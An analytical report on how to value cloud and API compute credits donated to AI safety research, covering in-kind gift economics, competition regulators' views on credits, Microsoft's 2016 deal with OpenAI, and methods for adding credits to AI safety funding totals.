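The gift cards are the closest match for a cloud credit because the holder can typically spend them with only one seller. Their average loss of 14 percent is based on only 32 cards, worth about $65 each. A small nonprofit with $1,000,000 to spend at one cloud provider is likely to lose a larger share, since it may run out of useful experiments long before it runs out of credit.

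Economists still disagree about whether presents are wasteful. PBS's *The economic waste of Christmas giving* (2013) reports that many economists in a University of Chicago survey rejected Waldfogel's view. Some arguments for presents, such as that they show affection or avoid the awkwardness of giving money, give a research group no reason to prefer a credit to cash.

Governments have often given tied aid, which resembles cloud credits because the recipient country must spend it with suppliers from the donor country. *The Tying of Aid*, Catrinus Jepma's 1991 study for the OECD, estimated that this raised the cost of goods and services by 15 to 30 percent, so a dollar of tied aid buys what 77 to 87 cents would buy on the open market. The gap in the worked case is wider, because the provider's list price of $4.00 is 60 percent above the market price. Jepma's figures cover only the higher price,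 so a country that would rather have bought something else loses more.

### Estimating the value for a safety group

None of these studies gives a percentage that an analyst can safely apply to every cloud credit, so the analyst needs evidence about the particular recipient. In the worked case, the nonprofit values the computing it used at 72 percent of its market price, but only because it would have bought just over half of those hours itself. A group that would have bought all of them would value them at the full market price, while one that would have bought none might value them at almost nothing.

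The analyst should start with the computing budget the group drew up before it expected to win the credit, because a group that counts on free computing may budget nothing for it. If no such budget exists, bills from earlier years and the computing costs in old grant applications can help the analyst estimate one. If the budget for the year was $200,000 and the market price was $2.50 an hour, the group would probably have bought about 80,000 hours.

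The next step is to ask which experiments the group would cut if the credit disappeared. Researchers can list their planned runs with the GPU-hours each needs, then mark those they would pay for from the salary budget. Those runs count at market price. A group may exaggerate how essential its experiments are, especially if the answer affects a funding decision, so its past behaviour is stronger evidence. If an earlier credit expired and the group then paid for half as many GPU-hours itself, the other half were probably worth less to it than the market price.

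Spending by similar groups provides a check. The best comparisons are groups that do the same kind of research and can spend their money as they like. If they spend about a fifth of their budgets on computing, a group with $1,000,000 a year would likely spend about $200,000. The number of GPUs should also make sense. Using 80,000 GPU-hours in a year takes about nine GPUs running continuously, which is plausible for two or three researchers who each use four at a time.

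These three steps show how many hours the nonprofit would have bought, but not what the extra hours are worth. To value the extra hours, the analyst can adapt Waldfogel's two questions. Suppose the nonprofit says it would pay at most $50,000 for the extra 70,000 hours but would want at least $90,000 to give them up. The whole credit is then worth between $250,000 and $290,000, with a midpoint of $270,000.

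A funder could get better evidence of what a credit is worth by offering recipients a real choice between credit and cash. The nonprofit in the worked case would take the credit over $250,000 in cash, but not over $300,000. A few such offers to different groups would be enough to show whether a programme's credits are worth closer to a quarter of their face value or to all of it.

The analyst should then subtract the cost of any extra work the credit creates. Suppose an engineer who costs $500 a day spends five days on the application, 18 on moving code and data to the provider's system, and five on reports to the donor. If setting up an account with a cheaper provider would have taken four days, the credit adds 24 days of work, or $12,000. This reduces the credit's value from $270,000 to $258,000.

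Such costs matter more for small credits. Two days of work at the same rate would cancel out the whole value of a $1,000 API credit. Failed applications also take time. If each application takes five days and only one in four succeeds, applicants together spend 20 days for each credit won.

### Lack of cash and lack of worth

Supporters of credits can argue that these methods undervalue them, because credits let groups run experiments they could not otherwise afford. The argument is strongest for groups with no money for computing. Most academic AI researchers, for example, have no cloud budget. If asked whether they would have bought the computing themselves, many would truthfully say no, even if it would greatly improve their work.

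A second fictional nonprofit has the same research plans as the first but no computing budget. Without the gift, it would rent no GPUs, so the credit's value is zero under a strict reading of the UK rule. But its cash-equivalent value is still $270,000, because the nonprofit would be just as well off with that amount in cash, which it would spend on 80,000 GPU-hours ($200,000) and staff ($70,000).

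A third nonprofit writes about AI policy and runs no large experiments. It would not have rented any GPUs either, so its accounts would also show nil. Given cash, it would spend all of it on salaries, so the credit really is worth almost nothing to it. To tell the two groups apart, an analyst has to ask what each would do with extra money as well as what it would have done without the gift.

The Canadian test creates the same problem. ARCA's *the silver guide to non-monetary transactions*, a guide for arts organizations, explains that volunteer labour generally fails the purchase test because the organization could not have afforded it. That result reflects the organization's lack of money rather than the volunteers' usefulness. In its 2023 proposal, the AcSB asked whether the test would let organizations record gifts that were critical to their work.

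The second nonprofit can still tell readers about its computing. The Charities SORP (paragraph 6.30) requires a note on donated resources that a charity has benefited from but not recorded. The note could give the number of GPU-hours and explain that the group had no money to rent them.

A survey can also undervalue the credit when the recipient has little cash. Principe and Eisenhauer point out that the amount people are willing to pay depends partly on their budgets. A group with $10,000 in the bank cannot offer $70,000 for GPU time, however much it wants the time. The analyst should ask such a group how much cash would be as good as the credit.

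However, a group's lack of cash does not make a credit worth more than the market price of the computing. If a credit pays for an experiment that needs $300,000 of computing, a $300,000 cash gift would have paid for it too. The provider might never have offered that much cash, which is a good reason to accept the credit, but the credit is still worth no more than $300,000 to the group.

The value of the experiment's results to other people is not a reason to value a donated GPU-hour above a rented one. The experiment might produce a discovery worth far more than $300,000 to them, but it would produce the same discovery on rented machines.

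A credit can be worth more than its market price when the recipient could not easily have bought the same thing. During the GPU shortage of early 2026, for example, a group with cash might still have had to wait for 256 connected GPUs, while a provider donating credits could have reserved them for the group's safety experiment. A credit may also save a group the trouble of comparing sellers.

Waldfogel allowed for another exception, in which the giver knows something that the recipient does not. A group that has only tested small models might decline to buy time on a large cluster, then use donated credit there and find that the larger experiments are the most useful work it has done. Its budget before the gift would understate what the credit was worth. If the group later spends its own money on similar experiments at $2.50 an hour, the analyst has good reason to value the donated hours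 at $2.50 as well.

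## Credits as a way to win customers

When a research group uses free credits, finds that it needs larger experiments and then pays for them itself, the provider benefits too. Cloud companies design many of their credit programmes to win such customers. Later sales can bring the provider's net cost for a credit well below the marginal cost of supplying it. It is also debatable whether a credit offered to win sales should count as a gift.

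### What competition authorities found

The UK government's glossary, which describes credits as an incentive for customers, comes from the Competition and Markets Authority's (CMA) inquiry into the cloud market. According to the CMA's *Appendix B*, most of the providers it contacted give credits to get customers to try their services, and some of these programmes target particular groups, such as start-ups. Most of the large customers it asked considered price, including discounts and credits, important or very important when choosing their main provider.

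In *Opinion 23-A-08* (2023), France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, distinguished two kinds of credits: small trial credits, which almost every provider offers, and support programmes for groups likely to innovate. The table gives the amounts it found at the three largest providers.

| Recipient | AWS | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| New customer on a trial | $1,000 | $200 | $300 |
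| Start-up | Up to $100,000 | Up to $150,000 | Up to $200,000 over two years |
| Researcher | No fixed maximum | Maximum between $25,000 and $90,000, for AI work | Up to $5,000 |
| Student | Up to $5,000 for graduate students | $100 | $200 |
| Nonprofit | $1,000 | $3,500 | None listed |

The Autorité saw little danger to competition in the trial credits, which are too small to run a business on. It was more concerned about the support programmes because they reach young companies just as those companies are choosing the technology they will build on. One provider told the Autorité that it wanted start-ups to build their future discoveries within its ecosystem.

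A large provider also told the Autorité that later income far exceeds the initial cost of its credits, and that the programmes usually earn a positive return within about three years. This is the most direct evidence that credits work as a sales tool. But a company that rivals accuse of selling below cost has a good reason to claim that its offers pay for themselves, and the published opinion contains no figures for checking the claim.

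Start-ups spend much less in credits than they are offered. One large provider reported that its French start-up customers used only 20 to 30 percent of their credits between 2018 and 2021. At another, the average start-up spent at most a tenth of what it was offered in 2021. These rates are lower than the 40 to 90 percent that seems reasonable for safety grants, probably because a start-up can collect a package of credits without planning any particular work. Low use also makes the programmes cheaper to run than the headline amounts imply. One provider warned the Autorité that the value of the credits it grants is well above its cost of supplying them.

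### How free computing leads to later sales

A company that builds its product on one provider's services often has to change the product before it can leave. For example, the Autorité notes that a customer that moves to another provider's managed database has to rewrite the code that uses the database. Staff also learn one provider's tools. One large customer told the CMA that retraining employees for another cloud reduces its productivity, although another said it hires people who know the platform it has chosen.

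Egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out, add to the cost of leaving. Providers usually let customers bring data in for free. At AWS's European prices in 2022, a customer that had used up its free allowance would have paid $4,300 to move 50 terabytes out. The French provider OVHcloud would have charged about €500 for the same transfer.

These costs probably matter less to a small interpretability group, which can run common open-source software on rented GPUs from many providers and may never use a managed database. Suppose the nonprofit in the worked case needs 18 days of an engineer's time at $500 a day to move its code and data, and pays $4,300 in egress fees. Leaving costs it $13,300, or about 17 cents an hour if it buys 80,000 GPU-hours in the following year. If a rival charges $2.50 an hour, the provider could therefore charge about $2.67 before the nonprofit would save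 money by leaving. At the list price of $4.00, the nonprofit would save $120,000 on computing by moving, so it would almost certainly go.

Fine-tuning services can be harder to leave. France's contribution to the OECD's *Competition in the Provision of Cloud Computing Services* (2025) described services that let a customer train a model and use it on the provider's machines but not export it. A safety group that had adapted a model this way would have to repeat the training elsewhere, which could cost far more than moving files.

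Publicity brings in sales from other customers. When a well-known laboratory runs on a provider's machines, others have reason to think the machines are good enough for demanding work. The provider can benefit from this even if the laboratory never pays full price.

### The dispute between large and small providers

Smaller providers told the Autorité that they could not match these credits. The large companies' offers can be up to ten times as large as theirs, and even a small company that matches the amount can rarely do so for as many customers. One of the smaller providers called the practice a way of "buying their customer base and locking in the market".

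The worked case helps explain the complaint. Before the credit arrived, the nonprofit planned to spend $200,000 on computing, probably with a rival that charged $2.50 an hour. The credit takes that sale away from the rival. To compete, the rival would have to supply 150,000 GPU-hours free, or 17 percent of a year's capacity for a company with 100 GPUs.

The large providers replied that credits are a normal commercial discount, that the amounts are similar across large companies, and that credits let new customers experiment at little risk. The Autorité agreed that start-ups benefit, since free computing lets them develop a product before they have much revenue. Large companies told it that credits had little influence on their choice of provider.

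The Autorité de la concurrence did not find that any provider had broken the law. However, it doubted that a rival with the same variable costs could offer similar credits and stay profitable. It added that if a dominant company gave credits that such a rival could not match, the practice might amount to an extreme loyalty rebate or even predatory pricing. In its summary of the opinion, the Autorité suggested that the European Commission study the impact of credits when it reviews the Data Act, an EU law that makes it easier to change cloud providers.

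### Legal limits on credits

France went further in 2024 with a law on the digital economy known as SREN. The new cloud rules are in article L. 442-12 of the French Commercial Code and carry penalties of up to €200,000 for an individual, according to *The SREN law*, a guide by the law firm Fieldfisher. While the bill was before parliament, a National Assembly committee adopted an amendment that left the details on credits to a government decree. The decree would define the types of credit, set a maximum life of no more than one year for each, and set the conditions for renewal (Le Hénanff, 2023, *Amendement no CS949*).

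A one-year cap on how long credits last would affect start-ups more than safety researchers, because Google's start-up offer ran for two years, while the research credits from Google and AWS already expire after one. A shorter term could hurt a research group, because more of its credit might expire unused. The conditions for renewal therefore matter as much as the cap.

France told the OECD in June 2025 that lock-in practices seemed to be intensifying as providers competed for generative AI start-ups. It suggested a European framework for credits, possibly as part of the 2026 review of the Digital Markets Act, which places extra duties on the largest digital companies.

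Since then, regulators have focused on the wider cloud market. The CMA's inquiry found that competition was "not working well", and AWS and Microsoft faced further investigation (DCD, *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA*). By October 2026 both companies had cut their switching fees, but the CMA wanted them to do more (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*). In the EU, the Data Act will end switching fees on January 12, 2027, according to Rijo's (2026) article on draft guidance from the Dutch regulator, *Cloud providers lose switching fees in January 2027, ACM guidance says*.

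PYMNTS's *Amazon and Microsoft Cloud Businesses Could Face Greater EU Regulation* (2026) reports that the European Commission said in June that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses should come under the Digital Markets Act. The question was still open on December 4, when Hale (2026) wrote in *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* that the two could become "gatekeepers", which have duties under the act.

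Cheaper switching weakens one of the ways credits lead to later sales, but perhaps only slightly. In *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, Hogg and Bulla (2026) argue that ending egress fees does little for competition while large providers keep bundling their services. The calculation above also suggests that ending these fees would have a limited effect for a research group, since $9,000 of the $13,300 cost of leaving is the engineer's time.

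### Microsoft's 2016 offer to OpenAI

Companies rarely publish what they hope to gain from a particular credit, but Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public emails and internal documents about discounted computing. They date from when OpenAI was a new nonprofit laboratory and Musk was its co-chair.

In 2016, OpenAI was using AWS under a deal that gave it $50 million of computing for $10 million. GeekWire found an internal Microsoft slide deck from that August that presented OpenAI as a chance to take a high-profile customer from AWS. The deck also mentioned a "halo effect" for Microsoft's new GPU service and the opportunity to reach developers and start-ups. Sam Altman, who led OpenAI with Musk, complained that Amazon had become difficult about terms, especially its "marketing commits".

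Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million in credits for $10 million if OpenAI agreed to "evangelize" Azure, Microsoft's cloud, as GeekWire reported when the emails first appeared in 2024. Musk wrote that the proposal made him feel nauseous. Altman replied that he had reacted the same way and that Microsoft had already agreed to drop that condition. Musk accepted the revised deal, adding that it would be worth far more than $50 million not to look like a marketing tool for Microsoft.

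Reports differ on what OpenAI paid. GeekWire's 2024 article interpreted the revised offer as a payment of $50 million with no strings attached. Two other documents suggest that $50 million was the discount. In August 2016, Altman told Musk he had negotiated a "$50 million compute donation" over three years. In a later email quoted in PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*, the Microsoft executive Brett Tanzer wrote that OpenAI had agreed to pay $10 million for $60 million of services.

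Tanzer's email also contains a rare estimate of a donor's cost. Microsoft had expected to lose $15 million on the deal over three years. OpenAI paid $10 million, so the expected cost of supplying the computing was $25 million, or 42 percent of its list price. Microsoft therefore expected the discount, which Altman called a $50 million donation, to cost it less than a third of that amount. However, the estimate was based on a certain pattern of use, and OpenAI used up the computing in half the time. If the $15 million included part of the cost of buying the machines, as a gross margin usually does, the marginal cost of using idle machines would have been lower still.

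In August 2017, Altman asked for help with a much larger project, which needed about $300 million of computing at list price. Jason Zander, who ran Azure's engineering, was willing to accept a loss that Microsoft could reasonably treat as "a marketing expense". He decided against the deal when his team estimated the loss at about $150 million. By January 2018, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, doubted that the company had gained much publicity from its existing arrangement with OpenAI. He also worried that OpenAI would move to Amazon and criticize Azure as it left. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026) also reports that Microsoft wanted to keep OpenAI away from Amazon.

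The credits did not tie OpenAI to one provider. It left AWS for Microsoft in 2016, then went to Google when Microsoft declined to support the larger project. OpenAI later committed to spending $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud, but Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI by then, so the 2016 discount can explain only a small part of that commitment, if any.

### Subtracting later profit from the cost

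The expected benefits can be subtracted from the cost of honouring a credit:

net cost = marginal cost − expected future profit − publicity value

In the worked case, the marginal cost is $30,000 if the machines would have stood idle and $375,000 if they were full. Suppose the nonprofit has a 10 percent chance of becoming a paying customer and bringing the provider $200,000 in later profit. The expected profit is $20,000, which reduces the net cost to $10,000 or $355,000. The next table leaves out publicity and varies only the chance of winning the customer.

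| Chance of $200,000 in later profit | Net cost, idle machines | Net cost, full machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $30,000 | $375,000 |
| 10% | $10,000 | $355,000 |
| 15% | $0 | $345,000 |
| 50% | −$70,000 | $275,000 |

If its machines would otherwise sit idle, the provider breaks even when the credit has a 15 percent chance of winning a paying customer. If publicity from the announcement is worth $10,000 to the provider, a 10 percent chance is enough. If the machines are already full, the provider would bear a net cost of $175,000 even if the sale were certain.

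The $200,000 needs checking, because profit is much smaller than revenue. If the nonprofit later buys 80,000 GPU-hours a year at $2.50, it pays the provider $200,000 a year. Each hour costs the provider $1.91 to produce, including the hardware, so its annual profit is about $47,000. At that rate, the provider would need more than four years to earn $200,000 in profit. Money that arrives over several years is also worth less than the same amount today. At a 10 percent cost of capital, four annual profits of $50,000 have a present value of about $158,000, and the net cost on idle machines rises from $10,000 to about $14,000.

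The calculation should include only profit that the credit causes. If the nonprofit would have become a customer anyway, the credit adds no later sales, and the provider may lose sales it would have made during the credit year. If the provider is still at full capacity when the nonprofit starts to pay, the nonprofit's purchases only replace another customer's. A shortage of capacity therefore raises the cost of a credit and, while it lasts, reduces the benefit of finding new customers.

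### Safety groups as future customers

A 10 percent chance may be too generous for a safety nonprofit. In 2023 AWS advertised up to $100,000 in credits for a start-up and $1,000 for a nonprofit, which suggests that the large providers expect less from charities than from start-ups. Most academic AI researchers have no cloud budget, so many could not become paying customers even if they liked the service. A group that does find money for computing can easily choose a cheaper specialist provider.

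Training researchers is a better commercial reason to support academics. The Autorité noted that students and recent graduates may use a provider's products for longer than other customers. A doctoral student who learns on one cloud may later advise a company on which cloud to use. But any one credit is likely to have a small effect, because junior researchers rarely choose their employer's provider, and large AI developers negotiate their contracts separately. If a credit trains five researchers, and each has a 2 percent chance of later bringing the provider $100,000 in profit, the expected benefit is $10,000. That is a third of the credit's cost to the provider when its machines are idle, but less than 3 percent of the cost when they are full.

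OpenAI's history is a reason not to value a recipient's possible future business at zero. A provider that supports hundreds of small laboratories can recover its costs if one of them becomes a large customer. But most safety groups do not plan to build commercial products, so they are less likely than start-ups to become large customers.

An AI developer that gives API credits can benefit even if it wins no later sales. If researchers find a way past its model's safeguards and report it privately, the developer has received testing that it might otherwise have paid for. The value of that testing should also be subtracted when calculating the developer's net cost, although an outsider would find it hard to estimate.

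### Whether the motive should matter

Under paragraph 6.8 of the Charities SORP, part of the UK's accounting rules, a charity cannot record an ordinary commercial discount as a donation, because such discounts are inducements to buy. If a provider gives every new customer $300 of credit to try its service, a charity that receives the same credit has not received a donation. The same reasoning applies to credits that depend on a promise to buy more computing, a condition the Autorité found in some of AWS's credit programmes.

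A $1,000,000 credit that a provider reserves for safety research is different because an ordinary customer could not get it. The provider may still hope for publicity, but so do many companies that give cash. A nonprofit that receives $100,000 through a programme open to any start-up falls between these cases. It got the offer on the same terms as a business, so its accountant has a strong case for treating the credit as a discount. This test depends on what other customers can get, which an accountant can check, rather than on the provider's motives.

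Promotion that a recipient agrees to provide, however, is part of the price. Suppose customers like OpenAI would have paid $40 million for the computing in Microsoft's original proposal, and the promised promotion was worth $5 million. Under the US accounting rule for transactions that are part sale and part gift, the contribution would be the $40 million minus the promotion and the $10 million in cash. That leaves $25 million, half the discount from list price. Musk's reply implies that he thought the promotion would have cost OpenAI far more than $5 million.

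The provider's reasons don't matter to someone who wants to know how much computing safety researchers have. The nonprofit can run the same experiments with its 150,000 GPU-hours whether the provider wanted to reduce the risks of AI or to sell more computing. At a 50 percent chance of later profit, the credit has a net cost of −$70,000 on idle machines, so an analyst who added up net costs would wrongly conclude that the gift had left the field with fewer resources.

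Net cost is the right measure for comparing how much donors give up. A company that gives $100,000 in cash and expects nothing back gives up ten times as much as a provider whose credit has a net cost of $10,000, even if the provider announced the credit as worth $1,000,000.

Knowing why a provider gives credits also helps a research group judge whether the support will last. A provider that gives them to find customers may stop if few recipients go on to pay, or if paying customers fill its capacity. Microsoft's executives were questioning their support for OpenAI little more than a year after announcing it, partly because it had brought them so little publicity. A nonprofit that depends on such credits should keep its code easy to move to another provider and know what the same computing would cost there.

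## Adding credits to a total for AI safety

Anyone estimating how much the world spends on AI safety has to value many credits at once, usually with far less evidence than the nonprofit in the worked case could supply. Researchers who track global health spending faced a similar problem with donated medicines and applied one correction to all of them.

### How global health researchers corrected for donated drugs

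The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, estimates annual health aid to low- and middle-income countries. *Tracking development assistance for health, 1990–2030* (Apeagyei, Bisignano and colleagues, 2025) estimates that nongovernmental organizations disbursed $10.4 billion of the $49.6 billion total in 2024. Many American charities have valued donated drugs at US wholesale prices, a practice that California's attorney general challenged in 2018, so copying their figures would overstate the aid.

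*Development assistance for health* (Murray, Anderson and colleagues, 2011) describes how IHME corrected the in-kind income reported on charities' tax returns. For each of 386 products, IHME compared the US wholesale price, the international price and the federal upper limit, which caps what the American Medicaid programme pays for certain generic drugs. It then used a regression to estimate how the federal upper limit related to the wholesale price, and applied the result to the in-kind income. This reduced that income by an average of 82 percent from 1990 to 2010.

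According to the *Methods Annex* for its 2011 report, IHME multiplies a charity's spending abroad by the share that goes to health and splits the result according to where the charity's revenue came from. It then applies the correction, reducing the in-kind part by a constant fraction. Suppose a charity spends $50 million abroad, 80 percent of it on health, and receives 60 percent of its revenue in kind. Its health spending is $40 million, of which $24 million is in kind. An 82 percent cut reduces the $24 million to $4.3 million, so the charity adds $20.3 million to the total for global health aid instead of $40 million.

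A constant fraction is easy to apply because IHME needs only published totals, not a list of every shipment. It gives a good overall total if the products in the comparison resemble what charities ship, but it can be badly wrong for a single charity. IHME would still cut the value of a charity's medicines by 82 percent if the charity had already used low international prices. A ratio calculated from drug prices also may not suit donated equipment.

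The size of the cut also depends on the comparison price. Murray and colleagues collected international prices but based the cut on the federal upper limit, which is another American price. International prices might have led to a different figure.

IHME's *Standalone Methods Annex Financing Global Health 2023* (2024) still reduces in-kind spending by a constant fraction, derived by comparing federal upper limits with average wholesale prices for drugs on the World Health Organization's list of essential medicines.

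IHME values another kind of in-kind support at cost. When an aid agency's staff manage grants and advise recipients, IHME estimates the value of their help from the agency's administrative expenses. In the 2011 annex, this support came to between 9.2 and 13.8 percent of the money the agencies transferred. The health total therefore combines a price for medicines with a cost for staff time. This probably does little harm, because an hour of a consultant's time costs roughly the same whoever pays for it. Combining prices and costs would be much riskier with cloud credits, because a provider with idle machines may spend less than a tenth of the market price to honour a credit.

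### The philanthropic total

Manifund, a nonprofit that runs an online grants platform, publishes the most complete recent list of AI safety funders, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The table shows the amounts as of November 1, 2026, in millions of dollars.

| Funder | Donated in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
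| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 |
| Sum of the rows | 566 | 1,852 |

These totals appear to include only money. None of the 13 funders is a cloud company, and the profiles of the largest funders describe grants and investments but no credits. An analyst can therefore add credits to the total with little risk of double-counting.

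Manifund calls many of its figures best guesses, and some of the errors are likely to be larger than any credit programme. Its $409 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025 combines $324 million from Coefficient's AI fund with $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, which may include work on risks other than AI. But Coefficient's public database leaves out some large grants. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, says it directed more than $75 million in 2025, so Manifund's figure of $60 million may be too low. The $35 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund is too high because it matches what the fund gave to all causes, not only AI.

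The 2026 column is even less certain. Coefficient's $1 billion is what it plans to give for work on catastrophic risks as a whole. By November, its database listed $287 million in 2026 grants from the two funds, and it had announced at least $240 million more that the database omits, part of it for a two-year grant. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was completing more than $130 million in grants to make society more resilient to AI, but it had published no list of them by November. Counting only these identified sums for the two largest funders would reduce the 2026 total from $1.85 billion to about $1.26 billion.

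Longview's row shows how quickly an estimate can change. The July version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* said that Longview's reported total since 2018 had risen from $89 million to $266 million in half a year. The bulletin doubled that increase to estimate giving for all of 2026, which gives about $354 million. By November its estimate was $200 million, a figure from hiring materials that Longview had since removed from its website.

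The table also leaves out governments. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million for the Safeguarded AI programme, according to *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. At the article's exchange rate, that is $79 million, more than any philanthropic funder in the table gave in 2025 except Coefficient.

### The Alignment Project

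The Alignment Project, a British-led fund, offers researchers up to £5 million in AWS credits, the largest credit gift with a published value. The UK government launched the project in July 2025 with more than £15 million in backing. It offered grants of up to £1 million, computing resources, and venture capital for companies working on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as their developers and users intend.

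The fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the AI Security Institute, the government body that runs the fund, put the new money at £12 million and reported that the first round drew more than 800 applicants from 42 countries and funded 60 projects.

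None of these announcements says whether the totals include the AWS credits, so the totals can be read in two ways. In the table, "other support" is mostly cash but may include computing from other donors.

| Reading | July 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The total includes the credits | £10M other support + £5M credits = £15M | £22M other support + £5M credits = £27M |
| The credits are additional | £15M other support + £5M credits = £20M | £27M other support + £5M credits = £32M |

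The AI Security Institute writes that the £27 million supports "the people, time, compute and collaboration" that alignment research needs. This is weak evidence that the total includes the credits, since the fund could also buy computing with cash. An analyst who guesses wrong will misstate the total by £5 million, counting the credits at face value.

The government and the institute do not appear to have published how much credit researchers have used. Since the first grants came in February 2026, grant holders are unlikely to have used much of it in 2025. If an analyst counts computing when researchers use it, nearly all of the gift belongs in 2026 or later, even though AWS announced it in 2025.

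At Transformer's exchange rate, the £5 million is about $6.7 million. Divided equally among the 60 projects, that would give each about $111,000, enough to run two H100 chips for most of a year at AWS's list price. But the projects will not need equal amounts. One group of economists is studying how rules and incentives could help people control AI systems, and may need very little computing. A Stanford group plans to test a new training method at a meaningful scale, and could easily use more than its share. A second round of applications was due to open in the summer of 2026, which would either divide the credits among more projects or let later projects use what the first group did not.

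The credits are also worth less than £5 million at market price. In September 2026, Lambda's price for a single H100 was 58 percent of AWS's list price. If AWS awards the full amount and researchers use 65 percent of it (the central estimate for safety grants), the computing is worth about £1.9 million. If the fund's February total of £27 million includes the credits, valuing them this way reduces it to £23.9 million.

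### Other credits for safety research

Several other companies offer computing to safety researchers. The table lists the gifts and programmes from 2025 and 2026 that have a stated value or a known recipient.

| Gift or programme | Stated value | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, for the Alignment Project | Up to £5 million in total | For researchers the project supports |
| Anthropic, for the Alignment Project | No figure | Computing, according to Transformer |
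| Google, to MATS | $100,000, estimated by MATS | Credits for one organization, awarded in November 2025 |
| Thinking Machines safety grants | Up to $50,000 per researcher | Only for its Tinker fine-tuning service |
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 per award | Public models only, 12 months, no renewal |

Anthropic also gives API credits to outside safety researchers. An analyst should leave out Coefficient's grants for API calls, which are already in the cash total, and value time on the Center for AI Safety's cluster separately.

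Only the gifts from AWS and Google have totals, which together come to about $6.8 million at face value. For the programmes that state a maximum per award, the analyst also needs the number of awards and their average size. To match the ceiling of the AWS gift, Thinking Machines would have to make 133 awards of $50,000, and OpenAI almost 6,700 awards of $1,000. A few large gifts therefore seem likely to account for most of the face value. Private agreements between companies and research groups could still change this conclusion, since neither side has to announce them.

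### Steps for adding the credits

An analyst who has found the gifts can add them to a cash total in five steps.

1. List each gift with its donor, recipient, face value, dates and terms. If the announcement gives only a maximum, find out how much the donor awarded.
2. Remove anything that already appears elsewhere in the total.
3. Choose one basis of value, such as the market price of the hours used.
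4. Apply that basis to every gift.
5. Publish the face value and the cash total beside the combined figure.

The second step, avoiding double counting, takes the most care. IHME's *Financing Global Health 2025* (2025) explains that health agencies often pass money to one another, so adding up their reports would count some dollars more than once. IHME follows the money from its source to the last agency that hands it out, and removes the transfers in between. A careless tally could count AWS's gift three times, in the company's own figures, in the Alignment Project's total and in the accounts of the researchers who use it.

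Cash can be double-counted in the same way. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* reports that FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, secured this money in 2025 from supporters including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. All three already have rows in Manifund's table, so adding FAR.AI's income would count much of it twice. Adding the Alignment Project's whole £27 million would also cause overlap, because Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund are among its backers. The size of that overlap is unknown because neither funder's contribution is public.

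Manifund says such overlaps in its table should not change the overall picture much. That looks right for 2025. The Tactical Opportunities Fund, for instance, made $1.75 million of its grants through Manifund, which is 0.3 percent of the total. The overlaps may be larger in 2026, because Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient's two main funders, is also paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main grant round. If Coefficient's $1 billion includes that money, the table counts it twice.

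An analyst of AI safety should also assign each credit to the years in which researchers use it, or state that the total shows credits awarded rather than used. Foreign aid raises the same issue because governments often commit it in one year and pay it over several. IHME has therefore estimated how donors spread their payments. For two-year Australian health projects, it found that about 60 percent was paid in the first year and 40 percent in the second.

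### Choosing a basis and keeping to it

The table brings together the figures for the $1,000,000 credit in the worked case.

| Basis of value | Amount | Share of face value |
|---|---|---|
| Face value | $1,000,000 | 100% |
| Whole credit at market price | $625,000 | 62.5% |
| Hours used at list price | $600,000 | 60% |
| Hours used at market price | $375,000 | 37.5% |
| Provider's marginal cost, full machines | $375,000 | 37.5% |
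| Provider's cost including new capacity | $286,000 | 28.6% |
| Cash-equivalent value | $270,000 | 27% |
| Value to the charity under UK rules | $200,000 | 20% |
| Provider's marginal cost, idle machines | $30,000 | 3% |
| Provider's net cost, idle machines, 10% chance of winning a customer | $10,000 | 1% |

The highest figure is a hundred times the lowest. If one analyst counts credits at face value and another counts them at the provider's cost, their totals for the same field can differ greatly even when they include the same gifts.

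Valuing every gift on the same basis can mean applying a different percentage of face value to each. For example, AWS, Microsoft and an AI developer whose model nobody else sells might each give $1,000,000 in credits, of which recipients use 65 percent. If the market price of an H100 is Lambda's $3.99 an hour, the hours used on AWS are worth $377,000 and those on Microsoft's cloud $211,000, because Microsoft's list price is higher. The API calls are worth $650,000, since a small customer would have paid list price for them. A constant fraction like IHME's would give all three gifts the same value.

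If there are too many small gifts to examine, an analyst can combine the two approaches. Suppose a field receives $10 million in credits, including $6 million from three large awards. The analyst gets the bills for those three and finds that the hours used were worth $3 million at market price. For the other $4 million, the analyst assumes the worked case's price ratio of 62.5 percent and a utilization rate of 40 percent, the low end of the range for safety grants. Multiplying the two gives 25 percent, so these credits are worth $1 million and the field's total is $4 million. Only a quarter of that total depends on the assumptions.

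A comparison between groups can mislead if the analyst corrects only some of the figures. In its 2011 annex, IHME compared the ten largest American charities, which spent $1.65 billion on health abroad in 2008, with the ten largest from other countries, which spent $503 million. IHME had reduced its figures for the American charities' in-kind spending but lacked the information to do the same for the others. If the other charities had also valued in-kind donations at high prices, the true gap was wider than reported.

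### Discounting the same credit twice

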